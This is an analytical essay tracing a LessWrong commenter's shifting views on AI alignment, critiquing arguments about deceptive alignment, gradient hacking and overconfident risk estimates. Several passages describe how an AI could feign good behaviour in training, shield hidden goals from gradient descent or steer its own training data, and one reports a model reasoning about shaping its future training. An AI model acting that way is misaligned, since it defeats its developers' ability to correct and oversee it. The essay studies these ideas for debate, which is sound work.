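# Noosphere89's LessWrong shortform and comment threads: a record of changing views on AI alignment

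## The shortform page and its quarrel with LessWrong

Noosphere89 is the pseudonym of a commenter who has argued since 2022, mostly on LessWrong, about how hard it is to make advanced artificial intelligence do what people want. LessWrong is a web forum that grew out of essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone. Its FAQ describes it as a community "dedicated to improving our reasoning and decision-making", but much of the discussion is about AI, and many regulars think a catastrophe is likely. Noosphere89 has spent a good part of their time there arguing that these regulars are too pessimistic.

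A post on LessWrong is a full article with its own title. A shortform, which the site also labels "quick takes", is a page where one user posts brief notes and anyone can reply. Readers vote on posts and comments, and the resulting score is the item's karma. Writers who change their minds can retract a comment. The site then notes that the author no longer endorses the comment but leaves the text in place, so later readers can still see it. The note doesn't include a reason, so readers have to guess it from the replies.

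Alignment, the central term in these debates, means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers or users intend. Developers train a modern neural network by gradient descent rather than writing goals into it line by line. The network is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters, written together as θ. At each step the training software measures the network's error L on some examples, works out whether a small increase in each parameter would raise or lower the error, and adjusts the parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it: θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where η sets the size of the step. After enough steps the network does well on the examples. But two networks with different aims could do equally well on them, and the procedure doesn't measure aims directly. This leads to the worry about deceptive alignment, in which an AI behaves well in training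 so that it can pursue other goals later.

The usual explanation for why an AI's other goals would be dangerous is instrumental convergence, the claim that very different goals give an agent reason to seek the same things, such as power and survival. A robot that wants only stamps, for example, has reason to avoid being switched off, because it would then collect fewer of them. Noosphere89 does not reject this claim, and by April 2025 was calling instrumental convergence "the reason general intelligence works at all" in *All of Noosphere89's Comments + Replies*. Their dispute with the forum is mostly about what real training produces.

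### Conjectures, retractions and a society of AIs

*Noosphere89's Shortform* opens with a promise to fill the page. By September 2025 it had 26 comments, including other people's replies and two deleted comments. The user's total karma was already 3,435 in April 2025, so most of the record is in posts and other people's threads. Copies of the shortform from that autumn show no names, dates or scores. The entries range from the philosophy of mind to a warning that economic selfishness will not protect people whose labour has lost its value.

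In one entry, Noosphere89 used the human brain as a yardstick for AI and proposed two conjectures related to scaling laws. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) describes these laws as statistical relationships between a system's capabilities and its parameters, compute or data. The weak conjecture is that parameters, compute and data within a factor of ten of the number of synapses in the human brain (roughly a hundred trillion) are enough for human-level language. The strong conjecture is that, with any type of neural network, similar scale is enough for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can match people across most intellectual work.

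The weak conjecture has held up, since language models became fluent with far fewer parameters than the brain has synapses. The strong one is harder to test because compute measures calculation and synapses are connections, so it is unclear what it would mean for one to be within an order of magnitude of the other. In the spring of 2025 Noosphere89 was more careful. They were "fairly sympathetic" to the view that language models could reach AGI, but thought people's main remaining advantage was learning how to learn over long stretches of time, and that nobody had yet shown that more compute alone would give models this ability.

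Another entry answers the philosopher John Searle. In 1980 Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese but replies to Chinese notes by following a rule book. The man's replies are fluent, but he understands none of them, so Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. Noosphere89 called this reasoning "Reverse Extremal Goodhart". In Extremal Goodhart, a correlation that holds in the ordinary range fails at extreme values. On their reading, Searle noticed that simulation had never come with understanding in real computers, then wrongly extended the pattern to a machine with unlimited time or energy, which could keep working at the rules until it understood every word.

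Noosphere89 is right that no physical machine could converse using a giant lookup table, because the number of possible conversations grows too fast. But this does not answer Searle, who did not argue from the track record of computers. The man in his Chinese Room can follow every rule perfectly and still recognize only the shapes of the symbols, and more time would just make him better at following rules. Many philosophers hold that enough processing of the right kind is understanding, but that needs an argument, and Noosphere89 took it for granted.

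One of the page's three retraction marks is on a note proposing that mathematics and logic are what remains of probability theory when the only allowed values are 0 and 1. A commenter replied that confidence in a proof can be a fraction, though it is usually close to 0 or 1, like confidence about what is written on a sheet of paper in plain view. The two may have been talking about different things, since a statement can be strictly true or false while a reader is less than certain of its proof. Noosphere89 retracted the note anyway. In September 2024 Noosphere89 returned to the subject, asking the forum what it means for an event to have probability 0 or 1. The question got 22 comments and a score of 1.

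The next retraction concerns a proposal that early AIs should be unable to change their own source code. Noosphere89 suggested this because many feared scenarios begin with a system rewriting itself to become smarter. A commenter saw little difference between an AGI that modifies itself and one that builds a better successor with the same goals on another machine. Noosphere89 answered that better hardware is hard to make, especially in secret, and cited Landauer's principle, which sets the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information. They believed this left little room to improve on the brain, which runs on about 20 watts. The commenter pointed out that an AI could put better software on an ordinary computer. The reply about Landauer is now marked as retracted, but the original proposal is not, though the objection damages it just as much, because a ban on self-modification achieves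 little if the system may write a new program.

Noosphere89 also proposed that no single AI should be able to do everything. They reasoned that human civilization survives terrorism and war because nobody can live or act alone, and this dependence lets society check people who break its norms. Perhaps AIs with similar dependencies would face similar checks.

A commenter thought that the comparison left out informants. Criminals with grand plans need accomplices, and accomplices talk, by choice or under threat. The commenter argued that Osama bin Laden was found because some members of his network also cared about their own survival, whereas AIs working toward one shared goal would have no member who put survival first. Someone else objected that a survival instinct should arise in AIs more readily than a plan to kill everyone. The reply used the example of the stamp-collecting robot, which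 values survival only as a means to get more stamps. If its capture threatened a conspiracy that would produce more stamps without it, the robot would keep quiet and let humans disconnect it.

Other commenters objected to the dependencies themselves. One described cooperation with humanity as a "small local maximum", worthwhile for a powerful AI only until it could replace human industry with its own. Another wrote that AIs which check one another amount to an "AI collective", which somebody would still have to align. These objections are strong for systems that improve themselves quickly and coordinate well, but dependencies might still give people more time with weaker ones. Noosphere89 returned to the speed of self-improvement in March 2025, asking whether AI control, the effort to get safe work out of possibly misaligned systems, depends on self-improvement not happening in a sudden burst.

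### Fears of doom as fan fiction

The harshest entry on the page is about LessWrong. Noosphere89 credited the idea to a Discord conversation with TurnTrout (the alignment researcher Alex Turner) and another user, JDP. They had observed that much writing about AI doom reads like good fan fiction, and that many worried people had arrived through two such works. One is *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, or HPMOR, a 660,000-word novel by Yudkowsky, who according to Arc has written millions of words of fan fiction "to communicate his worldview and fears". The other is *Friendship Is Optimal*, a My Little Pony novella in which, according to *Varieties of Doom*, a superintelligence named CelestAI creates a custom social circle for each person who has uploaded their mind.

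Noosphere89 then went further, arguing that LessWrong members had carried assumptions from the stories into what they considered serious analysis, especially of deceptive alignment. Because the plot of a story doesn't show how a real AI will behave, Noosphere89 argued, people on LessWrong were "fundamentally writing fanfiction" and much of their output on AI was "essentially worthless". Noosphere89 made exceptions for a few researchers, including John Wentworth, Chris Olah and Neel Nanda, but concluded that one could reasonably believe that "classic AI risk almost certainly doesn't exist".

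Two tweets follow the argument. In one, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, asks whether SkyNet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films, could have taken over if its code had been open source. Noosphere89 answered "maybe???". In the other, the writer calls AI doom a very good meme, with high stakes, good and evil, and superintelligence in the role of magic. LeCun's tweet dates from 29 October 2023, so Noosphere89 wrote the passage on or after that date, during the period when they were most confident.

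The page's third retraction mark comes right after the second tweet. The tweets seem to end the original entry, and if they do, Noosphere89 has withdrawn the whole fan-fiction argument. But the stored copies don't show where each comment begins and ends, so the mark could belong to a short follow-up containing only the tweets. Either way, it would be one of several public withdrawals. Noosphere89 also took back a claim that Yudkowsky had advocated violence, after other commenters persuaded them it was wrong, and removed their signature from a petition.

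The first commenter to reply quoted the sentence about fiction being the foundation of doom content and said it seemed "pretty clearly false to me". Noosphere89 answered that they might weaken the claim, and accepted that the commenter's own circle did not base its research on fan fiction. But they still worried about the non-experts, because many members had probably come through HPMOR and *Friendship Is Optimal*, anyone could post and collect karma, and nothing like the discipline of science steered newcomers away from bad ideas. A self-described "doomer" then reported that they had deliberately avoided HPMOR for this reason and read little fiction of any kind. Noosphere89 replied that they had not wanted to have so drastic an effect on anybody.

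Noosphere89 was wise to retreat from the claim that LessWrong came into existence "basically through fanfiction", because the history does not support it. The forum opened in 2009, a year before the first chapters of HPMOR and three years before *Friendship Is Optimal*. jimrandomh, one of its developers, dates his own involvement to Overcoming Bias, the blog where Yudkowsky published before LessWrong opened. The idea of a machine that designs ever better machines goes back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1965. Yudkowsky's novel may well have brought in a large share of later members, but Noosphere89 offered no survey, and one doomer who avoids fiction cannot show whether that share was large or small. Enjoying such stories also does not show that readers confuse them with evidence. Brodski labelled *The Real Fanfic Is The Friends We Made Along The Way*, a comic tale about an almost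 aligned AI, as a short story at the top of the LessWrong post.

Even if the history were right and most members got their fears from novels, that would not show the fears to be false. Let H be the claim that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe, and E the fact that many people on LessWrong believe it. By Bayes' rule, the odds on H after learning E are the earlier odds multiplied by P(E | H) / P(E | not H). If members would have absorbed the belief from fiction whether or not it was true, the two probabilities are about equal, the ratio is close to 1, and E should leave the odds about where they were. An outsider inclined to defer to the forum because so many clever people there agree would then lose that reason to believe H. But only arguments and evidence about AI could lower the odds to "almost certainly doesn't exist".

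Noosphere89 partly saw this. They wrote that the entry did not replace their case against doom on the merits, and offered it as an explanation of why so many people had gone wrong. Yet in the same entry they gave the fictional origin of the fears as the reason they were "so confident in my predictions", which treats an explanation of why people were wrong as further evidence that they were. Such explanations are also easy to come up with for either side. In another comment, Noosphere89 suspected that companies like DeepMind resist warnings about AI because taking them seriously "would kill their business models". Neither the fictional origin of the fears nor the companies' financial motive is much evidence about what a trained network will do.

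*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) makes the complaint in a better way. It also uses the word "stories", but it objects to a lack of evidence. It argues that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* ought to be full of evidence, given its title, and is not, which anyone can check by reading the book.

### Is LessWrong simply wrong?

Noosphere89 had put the doubt more openly in February 2023, when they asked the forum, "How seriously should we take the hypothesis that LW is just wrong" about AI's impact on the century? A comment by the user 1a3orn about troubling signs in the forum's alignment discussions had prompted the question. Noosphere89 asked how likely it was that AI would have no great impact by 2100, how likely it was that alignment would be easy enough for standard machine learning methods, and how well LessWrong reasons.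 They especially invited critics to answer.

The top answer came from jimrandomh, who considered the first matter as settled as theism and thought a forum needs to take some basics for granted to make progress. Another user downvoted him for his tone but agreed with the substance, since AI had already changed the world. Jimrandomh also expected a community that puts so much effort into thinking well to do better at it than the world at large. His most useful answer was on alignment, whose difficulty he wrote could range from nearly impossible in the time available to a problem that solves itself. In his view, people who lead AGI projects think alignment is easier, though still not easy, and the difference is enough to change their view of whether to hurry. He leaned toward hard himself, but added that his estimate could change a lot without changing what he thought people should do.

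A critic accepted the invitation and compared LessWrong to an imaginary forum obsessed with the dangers of time travel. Its members write persuasive essays, greet every quantum experiment with dread, and ignore holes in the theory that outsiders find obvious. The critic thought some LessWrong posts came close to science-fiction fan fiction. These comments came at least eight months before LeCun's tweet. The critic also gave reasons that people could dispute. Nobody had seen software repeatedly improve itself, and an AI trying to take over would have to master supply chains and factory know-how that nobody has written down. Others replied that nature offers no examples of steam engines either, and that a gorilla could not have foreseen the tranquilizer dart. The first reply is fair. The gorilla example shows that a stronger mind may find unforeseen methods, but not how likely anyone is to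 build such a mind with hostile aims.

Another answer is relevant to Noosphere89's later optimism. A commenter thought that if the first AGIs came from language models, they would probably be aligned well enough not to exterminate anyone, because they imitate people. But the commenter argued that this would help little in the longer run unless those AGIs also prevented more dangerous successors from being built.

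LessWrong readers received Noosphere89's next general criticism of the community much better. In December 2023 they shared an essay from the site beren.io under the title "The problems with the concept of an infohazard as used by the LW community". An infohazard is a piece of true information that could do harm if it spread, such as a recipe for a weapon. The idea complicates arguments about AI, because skeptics ask for detailed accounts of how a disaster would happen, while people who fear one may withhold the details in case they help cause it. Whatever the merits of that caution, an argument that stays private gets no outside criticism, and a vague public version is easy to mistake for fiction.

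The linkpost was already first in an April 2024 ranking of Noosphere89's posts by score, with the February question second. A year later the list of their twenty latest posts, which no longer reached back to the question, included these:

| Post | Date | Points | Comments |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Infohazard linkpost | December 2023 | 75 | 43 |
| "When is reward ever the optimization target?" | October 2024 | 37 | 17 |
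| "My disagreements with 'AGI ruin: A List of Lethalities'" | September 2024 | 36 | 46 |
| "Arguments for optimism on AI Alignment" | October 2023 | 28 | 129 |

Noosphere89's highest-voted post on LessWrong was a linkpost to someone else's essay. The most debated was Noosphere89's own case for optimism, which drew three times as many comments as the linkpost but little more than a third as many points. By then its title included a warning that Noosphere89 did not endorse "this version" and would upload a new one soon.

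## Whether training produces hidden goals: from pessimism to near-certainty, 2022 to 2023

Noosphere89 shared much of LessWrong's pessimism before they came to argue that it was excessive. In July 2022 they posted a comparison of rival theories of the technological singularity, the point at which machine intelligence changes the world beyond recognition. They thought the change would be gradual and that an AI would need years to take over, but this did not reassure them much. In the comments they described the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI as "oscillating towards 30-60% this century" and called for more money and researchers for alignment.

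The case for gradual change rested on Landauer's principle, which Noosphere89 also used on the shortform. A commenter replied that physical limits are too loose to settle anything. By the commenter's arithmetic, quantum mechanics would allow a computer with the mass of the Earth to perform about 3 × 10⁷⁵ operations per second, while the fastest systems of the day ran at about 10¹⁸. Noosphere89 answered that they had meant ordinary computers, whose limit they put some 35 orders of magnitude lower. Even that lower limit is about 10²² times the speed of the fastest systems. The commenter also asked whether an intelligence explosion that took a week instead of a day would still count as an explosion.

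Deceptive alignment was the main reason for Noosphere89's pessimism. In early comments on the Alignment Forum, LessWrong's sister site for researchers, Noosphere89 called it "the default state" unless people learned to look inside networks well enough to detect it. They wrote that the problem seemed "almost impossible to address" as long as networks were "essentially black boxes". Partly because Noosphere89 expected AIs to become deceptive and seek power by default, they also gave a 90% chance of failure to a new alignment organization founded by Andrew Critch and Nick Hay.

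Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, held a similar view. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, posted as evhub (2022), he argued that deceptive alignment was the default outcome and the source of most existential risk from AI. Noosphere89 cited him in an early comment. In another, they replied to a writer who had noticed that a popular argument for deception would count against every possible loss function, even a perfect one, and said this might be "the cleanest explanation for why alignment is so hard by default". Alex Turner replied that the argument was "bogus", and Noosphere89 later retracted the comment.

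### Counting goals and counting gas particles

By the autumn of 2023, Noosphere89 had changed sides. In a long comment written no later than 2 October, Noosphere89 went through a Twitter argument between Liron Shapira, who expects disaster, and Quintin Pope, a machine-learning researcher who does not. Shapira had appealed to instrumental convergence and the orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. He considered both "extremely simple logical deductions".

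Pope replied with a deliberately bad argument about air. The particles in a room are equally likely to be in any arrangement, and the pressure on a wall could in principle take a vast range of values, very few of which a person could survive, so everyone in the room should expect to die. The mistake is counting pressures instead of arrangements of particles, nearly all of which produce the same mild, even pressure. Pope thought pessimists make this mistake when they count the goals an AI might have and notice that most are bad. Training searches over parameter settings, and a huge number of settings may produce the same few goals.

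This is a good objection to counting goals, but it doesn't show that AI will be safe. Physicists can calculate the pressure that most arrangements produce, but nobody has calculated which goals most well-trained networks have. Most of those networks could share a goal that nobody wants. Shapira conceded that orthogonality shows only that an AI *can* have goals incompatible with ours, but argued that giving it the right goal would still take precise engineering.

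Noosphere89 sided with Pope and told Shapira that the arguments for doom were "basically entirely wrong". Another user, Amalthea, complained that just announcing that one's side is right adds nothing. Noosphere89 accepted the criticism and later that month wrote *Arguments for optimism on AI Alignment*, partly to supply the missing reasons.

### Evolution and the factor of a billion

The post begins with the sharp left turn, Nate Soares's prediction that an AI's abilities will at some point generalize much further than its alignment. Soares draws an analogy with human evolution. Natural selection favoured hunger and sexual desire in apes because these helped them pass on their genes. Their human descendants became clever enough to understand genes and invent condoms, but did not start trying to spread their genes.

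Noosphere89 took most of the reply from Pope. In human history, evolution is the outer optimizer and changes the genome about once a generation. The brain is the inner optimizer and learns throughout life. Pope put *r*, the number of inner steps for each outer step, in the billions for humans, which is about right if a brain adjusts itself once a second, since people reach a billion seconds at age 31. For most of history, nearly everything a person learned was lost when that person died. Culture let people pass on their knowledge and add to it, so abilities grew far faster than selection could adjust what people wanted.

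For AI, the post puts *r* between 0 and 40. If both numbers measured the same thing, gradient descent would correct the inner learner at least 10⁹ / 40, or 25 million, times as often as evolution did. The 40 comes from research on meta-learning, where an outer training loop prepares a network to learn new tasks in an inner loop. One method used 10 to 40 times more computing power in the inner loop, and later researchers got about the same performance with almost none. These figures describe the computing power used in one kind of experiment and set no upper limit for other AI systems.

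The post's better point is that developers can choose *r*. A developer can stop an AI and retrain it at any time, whereas evolution could not interrupt a life to correct someone's values. Noosphere89 had also quoted a proposed warning sign, a part of the system that updates its parameters about a billion times as often as the outer optimizer does. Language models also learn from the text in front of them without changing any parameters, so this check would miss that learning. A commenter raised this kind of learning and thought that better memory could let it replace much of ordinary training. If each word counts as a step, a model that reads a billion words between two updates has the same *r* as a human.

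Another commenter thought Noosphere89 had picked the wrong outer optimizer. In this commenter's analogy, AI researchers correspond to evolution, because they copy and recombine designs much as organisms pass on genes, and gradient descent corresponds to learning within a lifetime. That makes *r* the number of training steps between generations of designs, which could be far more than 40. The commenter was still fairly hopeful, since humans as a species have been an enormous genetic success even though many people choose not to have children.

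David Xu, who argued with Noosphere89 on Twitter, doubted that a vast gap was necessary. Xu expected misalignment wherever training left a difference between the intended goal and the learned one, because the difference would grow as the AI became more capable. Noosphere89 expected gradient descent to remove such differences. If Xu is right, a low *r* rules out one way disaster could happen but not others.

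The post also denies that humans are an example of a goal going wrong in a new environment. Pope objected to the common claim that evolution trained humans to want gazelle meat and that they then wanted ice cream instead. He pointed out that the people who learned to want gazelle meat were not the ones later given ice cream. Modern people grew up with ice cream, and their brains rewarded them for eating it. Ancestral and modern humans are therefore like two systems that were trained differently, and comparing them is poor evidence about whether a single AI would behave one way in training and another way in use. Pope is right about this, but developers could still choose a bad reward. Sweetness was once a decent guide to nutritious food and later became a bad one, and a developer's measure of good behaviour could fail in the same way.

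### Reading a network and knowing what to reward

The second premise is that AIs are "white boxes", a phrase borrowed from Nora Belrose, another machine-learning researcher. Developers can see and change any parameter of a network, which nobody can do with a brain. Belrose meant the term in the computer-security sense, where a white box is a program whose code people can inspect. She added that developers don't have to find useful changes by hand, because gradient descent automates the search.

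Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain's reward system for clues to AI safety, said this was "a black box with a button on the front panel" labeled with the name of the training method. He would call a model a white box if he could explain its choices. He proposed that everyone agree that future programmers will be able to see and train the parameters, and that explaining why a language model gave one answer instead of another might take decades of work. Noosphere89 then added a note about the definition to the post.

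Noosphere89 had been less confident only weeks earlier. In the comment on Shapira, they wrote that Belrose "definitely overestimates the easiness" and that they did not believe people could analyze or manipulate current networks at no cost. In the October post, they wrote that developers can already manipulate such programs "at essentially no cost to us", but gave no new evidence that networks had become easier to understand.

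Noosphere89 wanted white-box access to do a specific job. The brain's innate reward system, they argued, uses simple rules to strengthen some connections and weaken others, and it reliably gives people empathy for friends, parental instincts and a desire for revenge. Developers have better access to an AI than the reward system has to a brain, so they should be able to instill values at least as reliably. (Noosphere89 also believed that human values are fairly simple to learn, which they argued at more length in 2024.)

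Byrnes agreed that the reward system is probably simple. He guessed that the part responsible for compassion and following norms might be a few hundred lines of code, but "nobody knows what they are". Noosphere89 replied that cruder rewards should be enough, and described the brain as training itself with methods like those engineers use on chatbots. This account of the brain is speculative, and it doesn't answer Byrnes, because a developer with access to every parameter can also apply the wrong reward very efficiently.

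The longest argument in the thread was over Noosphere89's claim that humans had "generalized correctly" to human values. A commenter called this a tautology because we learn what human values are by watching how people behave, so people's behaviour will mostly fit them. The commenter compared the claim to a card trick in which the magician lets you pick any card, looks at it, and says it was the one he wanted you to pick.

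Noosphere89 reworded the claim so that it could have been false. People could have pretended to be kind for 25 years and then murdered their friends, but almost nobody does. The commenter pointed out that few people could gain much by doing this. Those who get a chance to seize great power through treachery sometimes take it. Noosphere89 had made nearly the same point in an early comment to the researcher Rohin Shah. They wrote that humans get along because no one is vastly more capable than anyone else, "rather than alignment successes", and predicted that alignment methods would fail badly at a threefold difference in capability.

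### Could a hidden goal survive gradient descent?

The third premise matters most for deceptive alignment. Some researchers fear gradient hacking, in which an AI interferes with its own training to protect its goals. Noosphere89 quoted at length from an earlier LessWrong post, "Gradient hacking is extremely difficult", which explains why gradient descent is hard to resist.

Each training step changes a parameter θᵢ by −η ∂L/∂θᵢ, where L is the error on the training examples. If the parameters behind a hidden goal raise L, the derivative shows which way to change them, and the step weakens the goal. Every parameter connected to the output gets its own update, so training can reach the goal wherever it is stored. The prospect of a lower error later doesn't protect the goal, because the formula includes only the current error. If a small change would cause a disaster further along, the slope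 at the present point doesn't reveal it, so training makes the change anyway and repairs the damage afterwards.

All of this assumes that the hidden goal raises the error, which a deceptive AI would try to prevent. If an honest network and a deceptive one give the same answers on every training example, their losses are equal. If those answers are also the best possible, the gradient is zero for both networks and training changes neither. A commenter made this objection, and the five properties of gradient descent that Noosphere89 quoted do not answer it.

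Noosphere89 replied that a slight initial bias toward helpfulness should be enough, provided that developers rarely rewarded bad behaviour. Training would then reach the honest network first. That may be true, but it is a claim about where training starts and which solutions it finds easily. Pope had made this kind of argument to Shapira. He thought networks tend to use many short computations in parallel rather than a few long ones, which would make elaborate scheming less likely, though he did not present this as settled science.

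One experiment supports the post. A user called DaemonicSigil had built a small artificial problem with 16 dimensions in which gradient descent produced an "optimization demon", a harmful process that sustains itself inside the system being trained. About two and a half years later, Ulisse Mini raised the number of dimensions to 1,000 and got very different results. Pope said this "weakly suggested" that demons become rarer as systems grow. In the comments, Noosphere89 treated it as a sign that the danger goes away in realistic conditions, which is too much to conclude from a toy problem millions of times smaller than a modern network.

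They were more careful about reinforcement learning, where an AI's actions help determine what it trains on next. They acknowledged that the post's defences apply fully only when a model has no influence over its training data. A commenter replied that this condition was already ceasing to hold, because developers had begun to train models on text written by models, and to use models to label data and criticize their own answers. An AI that can influence its training data could try to act in ways that lead training to preserve its goals, without tampering with the gradient.

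*GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, an October 2026 report by the safety lab Apollo Research, found reasoning of this kind in a language model. Without prompting, GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned about how its actions during training would shape future models. Noosphere89 had argued that AIs would have no incentive to interfere with their training. GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted. This is more reassuring than Hubinger's theory would suggest, but Apollo warns that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals. A model can reason about its training without steering it, so the finding counts against Noosphere89's claim about incentives more than their claim that gradient descent corrects hidden goals.

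### What counts as a security mindset

The fourth premise of the post is that a "security mindset" misleads people about AI. Yudkowsky took the term from the security expert Bruce Schneier, who used it for the habit of thinking about how things can be made to fail, and has long urged AI researchers to adopt that habit. In the examples, which again come from Pope, a rocket explodes if you double the size of its fuel tanks, but a neural network often still works if you double its size, swap neighbouring layers or join part of it to part of another model.

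One commenter answered that the rocket analogy was about alignment, meaning where the rocket goes, and that doubling the thrust in a manoeuvre would make it miss the moon. Another thought Pope and Noosphere89 were describing good programming practice instead of Schneier's idea, which had little to do with computers; Schneier's article opens with a company that sells ant farms by post. A chatbot may keep working when somebody deletes a few of its parameters, but people can still talk it into saying things its developers tried to prevent.

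A user called Iceman then argued that real security experts follow a different rule: show a working attack or be quiet. Noosphere89 liked this rule because critics had demonstrated few of the failures they predicted. Others in the thread said it was a useful norm for assigning credit but a poor guide to what is safe. For example, Mozilla's programmers fix some crashes as security flaws before anyone has exploited them, and cryptographers held a conference on defending against quantum computers in 2006, when the best demonstration was a machine that had factored the number 15. Another commenter noted that Mozilla has thousands of past attacks to learn from, and alignment researchers have nothing comparable.

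Noosphere89 has a fair complaint about people who predict a specific failure and never have to demonstrate it. But the post argues that security thinking is unnecessary because alignment mostly involves no adversary, and this depends on its premise that gradient descent removes hidden goals. If some survive, a capable AI could look for the rare situation in which its safeguards fail, which is when a security mindset is most useful.

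### One chance in ten million

Noosphere89 first concluded from these premises, with more than 99.99999% confidence, that AI would be friendly, which leaves less than a one in ten million chance of failure. They did not expect anything much worse than an AI "messing up a kitchen". A commenter asked whether Noosphere89 meant that they were, say, 70% confident in a theory that predicts AI will almost always turn out well. Noosphere89 replied that they meant the higher figure.

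In 2022 the estimate had been 30% to 60%. The old and new estimates cover slightly different outcomes, but to get from one to the other by Bayes' rule, Noosphere89 would have needed evidence that favoured safety by between 4 million and 15 million to one. They thought this was possible, citing Mark Xu's essay "Strong Evidence is Common" and the thousands of years in which the brain's reward system had given nearly everyone much the same values. Strong evidence is indeed common. If a stranger tells you her name, a guess that began at one in a million becomes almost certain. But a commenter replied that Xu's examples all involve a trusted source who knows the answer, and nobody could tell Noosphere89 how superhuman AI would turn out.

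The estimate also requires near-certainty that the argument is correct. The chance of failure is at least the chance that the argument is wrong multiplied by the chance of failure if it is wrong. If the second chance is only 10%, then to keep the total at one in ten million, Noosphere89 would have to be 99.9999% sure of the whole argument, including its account of how brains learn and its forecast of how people will train future AIs.

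Other optimists were less extreme. Wheaton's *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* argued for a ceiling on deceptive alignment alone that was 100,000 times Noosphere89's figure. In a message that Noosphere89 quoted in their defence, Belrose said that perhaps she should feel comfortable with a one in 100,000 chance of doom, because she used to believe in doom and gave even lower odds to Christianity. That is still a hundred times Noosphere89's figure. The comparison with Christianity is weak, since finding out that one believed something for bad reasons doesn't make it almost certainly false.

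Commenters objected to the number more than to any single premise. One called it "absurdly overconfident". They said they would downvote Yudkowsky for being 99.99% sure of doom, and that Noosphere89 had added more "silly zeros" with looser arguments. Another thought that arguments in such a poorly understood field could justify putting the risk of extinction anywhere between 10% and 90%, "but nothing more extreme than that". The 10% floor is itself a guess, and a good argument could justify a lower estimate, but not one in ten million when nobody had yet built the kind of AI in question.

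Noosphere89 removed the nines and added corrections until the post became, in their word, a "patchwork". They planned to take it down and publish a better version. A commenter objected that this would also remove a discussion other people had written, and suggested changing the title instead. Noosphere89 agreed, admitting that "in hindsight, I clearly was overconfident", though they still endorsed parts of the post. They published the new version eleven months later, in September 2024.

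## Whether human values are easy to teach: the arguments of 2024 and after

By the autumn of 2024 Noosphere89 had an argument for optimism that did not need seven nines (99.99999%). It started from what people want rather than how gradient descent works. Noosphere89 thought language models had shown that a long-held view on LessWrong was mostly wrong. On that view, human values are complicated and fragile, so anyone who tried to write them down would leave something out, and a powerful AI would then build a world without it. But a model trained on human writing can usually tell a kind act from a cruel one, although nobody programmed a definition of kindness. Noosphere89 concluded that human values are simpler than people had assumed, depend more on data, and can be specified without drastic error.

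Researchers often divide alignment into an outer problem, choosing the right goal to train for, and an inner problem, getting the trained system to adopt that goal. Noosphere89 described the evidence from language models as "a big advance on outer alignment" but not a complete solution.

In 2024 Noosphere89 said that data shapes 80% to 90% of human values, "if not more". This idea grew out of the October 2023 post's claim that a few simple rules built into the brain are enough to produce empathy. If so little is innate, human values must come mostly from something else. In comments stored in April 2026, Noosphere89 still held that inductive biases, a learner's built-in leanings toward some solutions over others, matter much less than people used to think.

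Nobody has measured that percentage, and it may not be a meaningful quantity. A commenter who had studied the brain for more than two decades replied that upbringing and innate drives interact and are both critical. If all children were born with the same drives, upbringing would explain every difference between them, but a child born without those drives, which a language model also lacks at the start, might learn none of the values.

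Calling human values "simple" can also mean either that a short program could produce them from scratch or that a short program could produce them with the help of a model that has already learned about the world from text. They seem simple in the second sense, because a brief instruction to be honest and kind gets sensible answers from a language model. This shows much less about the first sense, since the model itself has billions of parameters. Noosphere89's argument needs values to be simple only in the second sense, because developers will have such a model. But a short instruction picks out whatever the model has learned to associate with those words, which may not be quite what people value.

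Thane Ruthenis argued that an AI might learn human values even if they are complicated, because an advanced AI will need many intricate concepts, including human psychology, just to predict what happens. Ruthenis was replying to an early comment that Noosphere89 later retracted. Alex Turner thought talk of simplicity was "an incorrect frame".

### How much evidence is in?

Noosphere89 defended the argument in a thread about forecasting on the shortform of another LessWrong writer, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel. Gietelink Oldenziel wrote that until about 2018 he had not seriously considered that AGI might arrive in his lifetime. He called this an error and gave Yudkowsky "a ton of Bayes points" for seeing the possibility early. He also credited Hans Moravec and Shane Legg with forecasting fairly precise dates decades ahead, but doubted that he should have put much trust in their forecasts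 at the time, because dozens of other forecasters had been wrong.

Noosphere89 agreed about the dates but said that Yudkowsky "got almost everything else incorrect about how superhuman AIs would work". By their account, LessWrong's opponents often denied that misalignment was even possible, and LessWrong users, having won those debates, concluded that misalignment was likely.

A commenter asked how anyone could say so already, arguing that there was little evidence about alignment so far and that, if Yudkowsky was right, most of the evidence might come too late to use. Noosphere89 answered that there was "quite a lot" of evidence and gave the argument from language models, citing a post by Matthew Barnett. The commenter replied that this was plausible and that time would tell.

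The evidence should change the minds of pessimists who thought that no machine would understand human values before it became dangerous. But another commenter, replying to the September 2024 post, said that people who expect abilities to advance faster than alignment also expect AGIs to understand human values "quite well" and "just not care". Both these pessimists and Noosphere89 would predict a chatbot that gives good moral answers, so those answers don't favor either view.

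The next objection in the thread was that an AI that starts with fairly good values might "self-reflect into evil", as people sometimes do. Another commenter thought this unlikely for a superintelligence, unless engineers had found an internal feature that tracked good and bad and simply held it in place, in which case the AI might reason its way out of that constraint. Noosphere89 treated reflection as one more unfamiliar situation, and said that the best single predictor of how values will change is the data a system has received. This is less helpful for a system that thinks for a long time, because by then much of its data is its own thoughts.

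A final critic found the position overconfident because "literally nobody knows how superhuman AI would work". The critic thought too many people had generalized from the language models of 2022 and 2023. Noosphere89 responded by restating the argument in one sentence. The objection deserved a fuller answer, because the models of those years learned mainly by imitating text, and developers have since relied more on other kinds of training.

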